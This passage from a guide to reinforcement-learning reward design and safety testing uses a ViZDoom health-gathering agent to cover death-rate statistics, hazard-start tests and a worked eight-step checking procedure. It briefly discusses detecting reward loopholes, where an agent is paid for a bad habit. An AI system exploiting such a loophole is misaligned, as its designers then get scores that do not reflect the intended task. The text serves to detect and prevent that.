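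The results also apply only to agents as skilled as those tested, since practice can lower a risk enough to make it worth taking. The designer should therefore compare the observed results with the break-even formula, using the lowest risk that a skilled agent might achieve.

Detecting rare deaths takes a lot of testing. If an agent survives 300 episodes in a row, its true death rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a death.

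### Dangerous starts and recordings

Ordinary test episodes rarely put a careful agent in danger, so they can't show whether it can escape. An agent may also have forgotten what is dangerous, as the DQN agents did after they stopped dying. A designer can test both directly by starting some episodes close to a hazard, with little health left, or at high speed.

Some of these situations will be hopeless, such as a car too close to a wall to stop, so the designer needs to know how often a good human player or a cautious hand-written controller survives from the same positions. These tests still miss dangers the designer hasn't imagined, and they can miss a problem that comes and goes during training. The medikit agent's scores, for example, dropped suddenly three times and then recovered, and its designers couldn't explain why. The designer should therefore test the exact version of the agent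 that will be used.

A designer can find out why an agent scores poorly by watching episodes. The agent in *ViZDoom* headed for medikits and backed away from dead ends, much as the researchers had hoped. But it often hesitated between directions, turning left and right on the spot while the acid drained its health. The researchers thought this hesitation was the most likely direct cause of its disappointing average score.

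To check whether the reward encourages a bad habit, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the estimated return of an episode with that of the same episode without the habit. If the original episode has the higher return, the designer has probably found a loophole in the reward. The medikit agent earned nothing by turning on the spot and lost health while doing it, so in that case the fault was in the learning.

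People can watch only a small sample of episodes, so they will probably miss rare deaths. A designer should watch every recorded death and some episodes chosen at random, including successful ones, because an agent that circles safely may still have good statistics.

### Working through one task

The following procedure applies these checks to the Health Gathering example. The agent gets 1 for each step it stays alive, −100 for dying and a bonus of 3 for each step it runs. Running carries a 1% risk of death per step.

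1. **Separate the rewards and set a limit.** The alive bonus and death penalty form the true reward, and the movement bonus is shaping. Suppose the designer accepts death in at most 1% of episodes of 2,100 steps, which is a risk of about 0.0005% per step.

2. **Score three episodes by hand**, without discounting and at the discount factor used in training.

| Episode | No discounting | γ = 0.99 |
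|---|---|---|
| Stay safe to the end | 2,100 | 100 |
| Run and die on step 100 | 300 | 217 |
| Run and survive to the end | 8,400 | 400 |

   Without discounting, staying safe beats running and dying. At γ = 0.99 the order is reversed, so the reward fails before any training.

3. **Calculate the tolerable risk.** By the break-even formula, a bonus of 3 makes running worthwhile at any risk below about 1.5% per step. Meeting the limit of 0.0005% would require a bonus below about 0.001, which is probably too small to help the agent learn. The designer could instead use potential-based shaping for position, with positive potentials for living states and 0 for death. Apart from the same starting potential in every case, staying safe then returns 100 and running to an early death returns 26.

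4. **Test the software.** The designer runs EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− through the same training code, then prints the rewards that reach the learner around a death, to make sure that nothing has clipped the penalty.

5. **Train with and without the shaping**, at least ten times each, and record the true return, the shaped return, each reward term and how every episode ended. If shaping increases deaths during training, the designer has to decide whether faster learning is worth them.

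6. **Test the finished agent on survival alone.** At least 300 ordinary episodes without a death would support the 1% limit. Separate tests should start with low health and no medikit nearby, and compare the agent with a careful human player.

7. **Watch the deaths and a random sample of other episodes.** If the agent has a bad habit, the designer scores an episode with and without it to see whether to change the reward or the training.

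8. **Repeat the calculations after any change** to the rewards, the discount factor or how often the agent makes decisions, and repeat the tests after further training or a change of algorithm.
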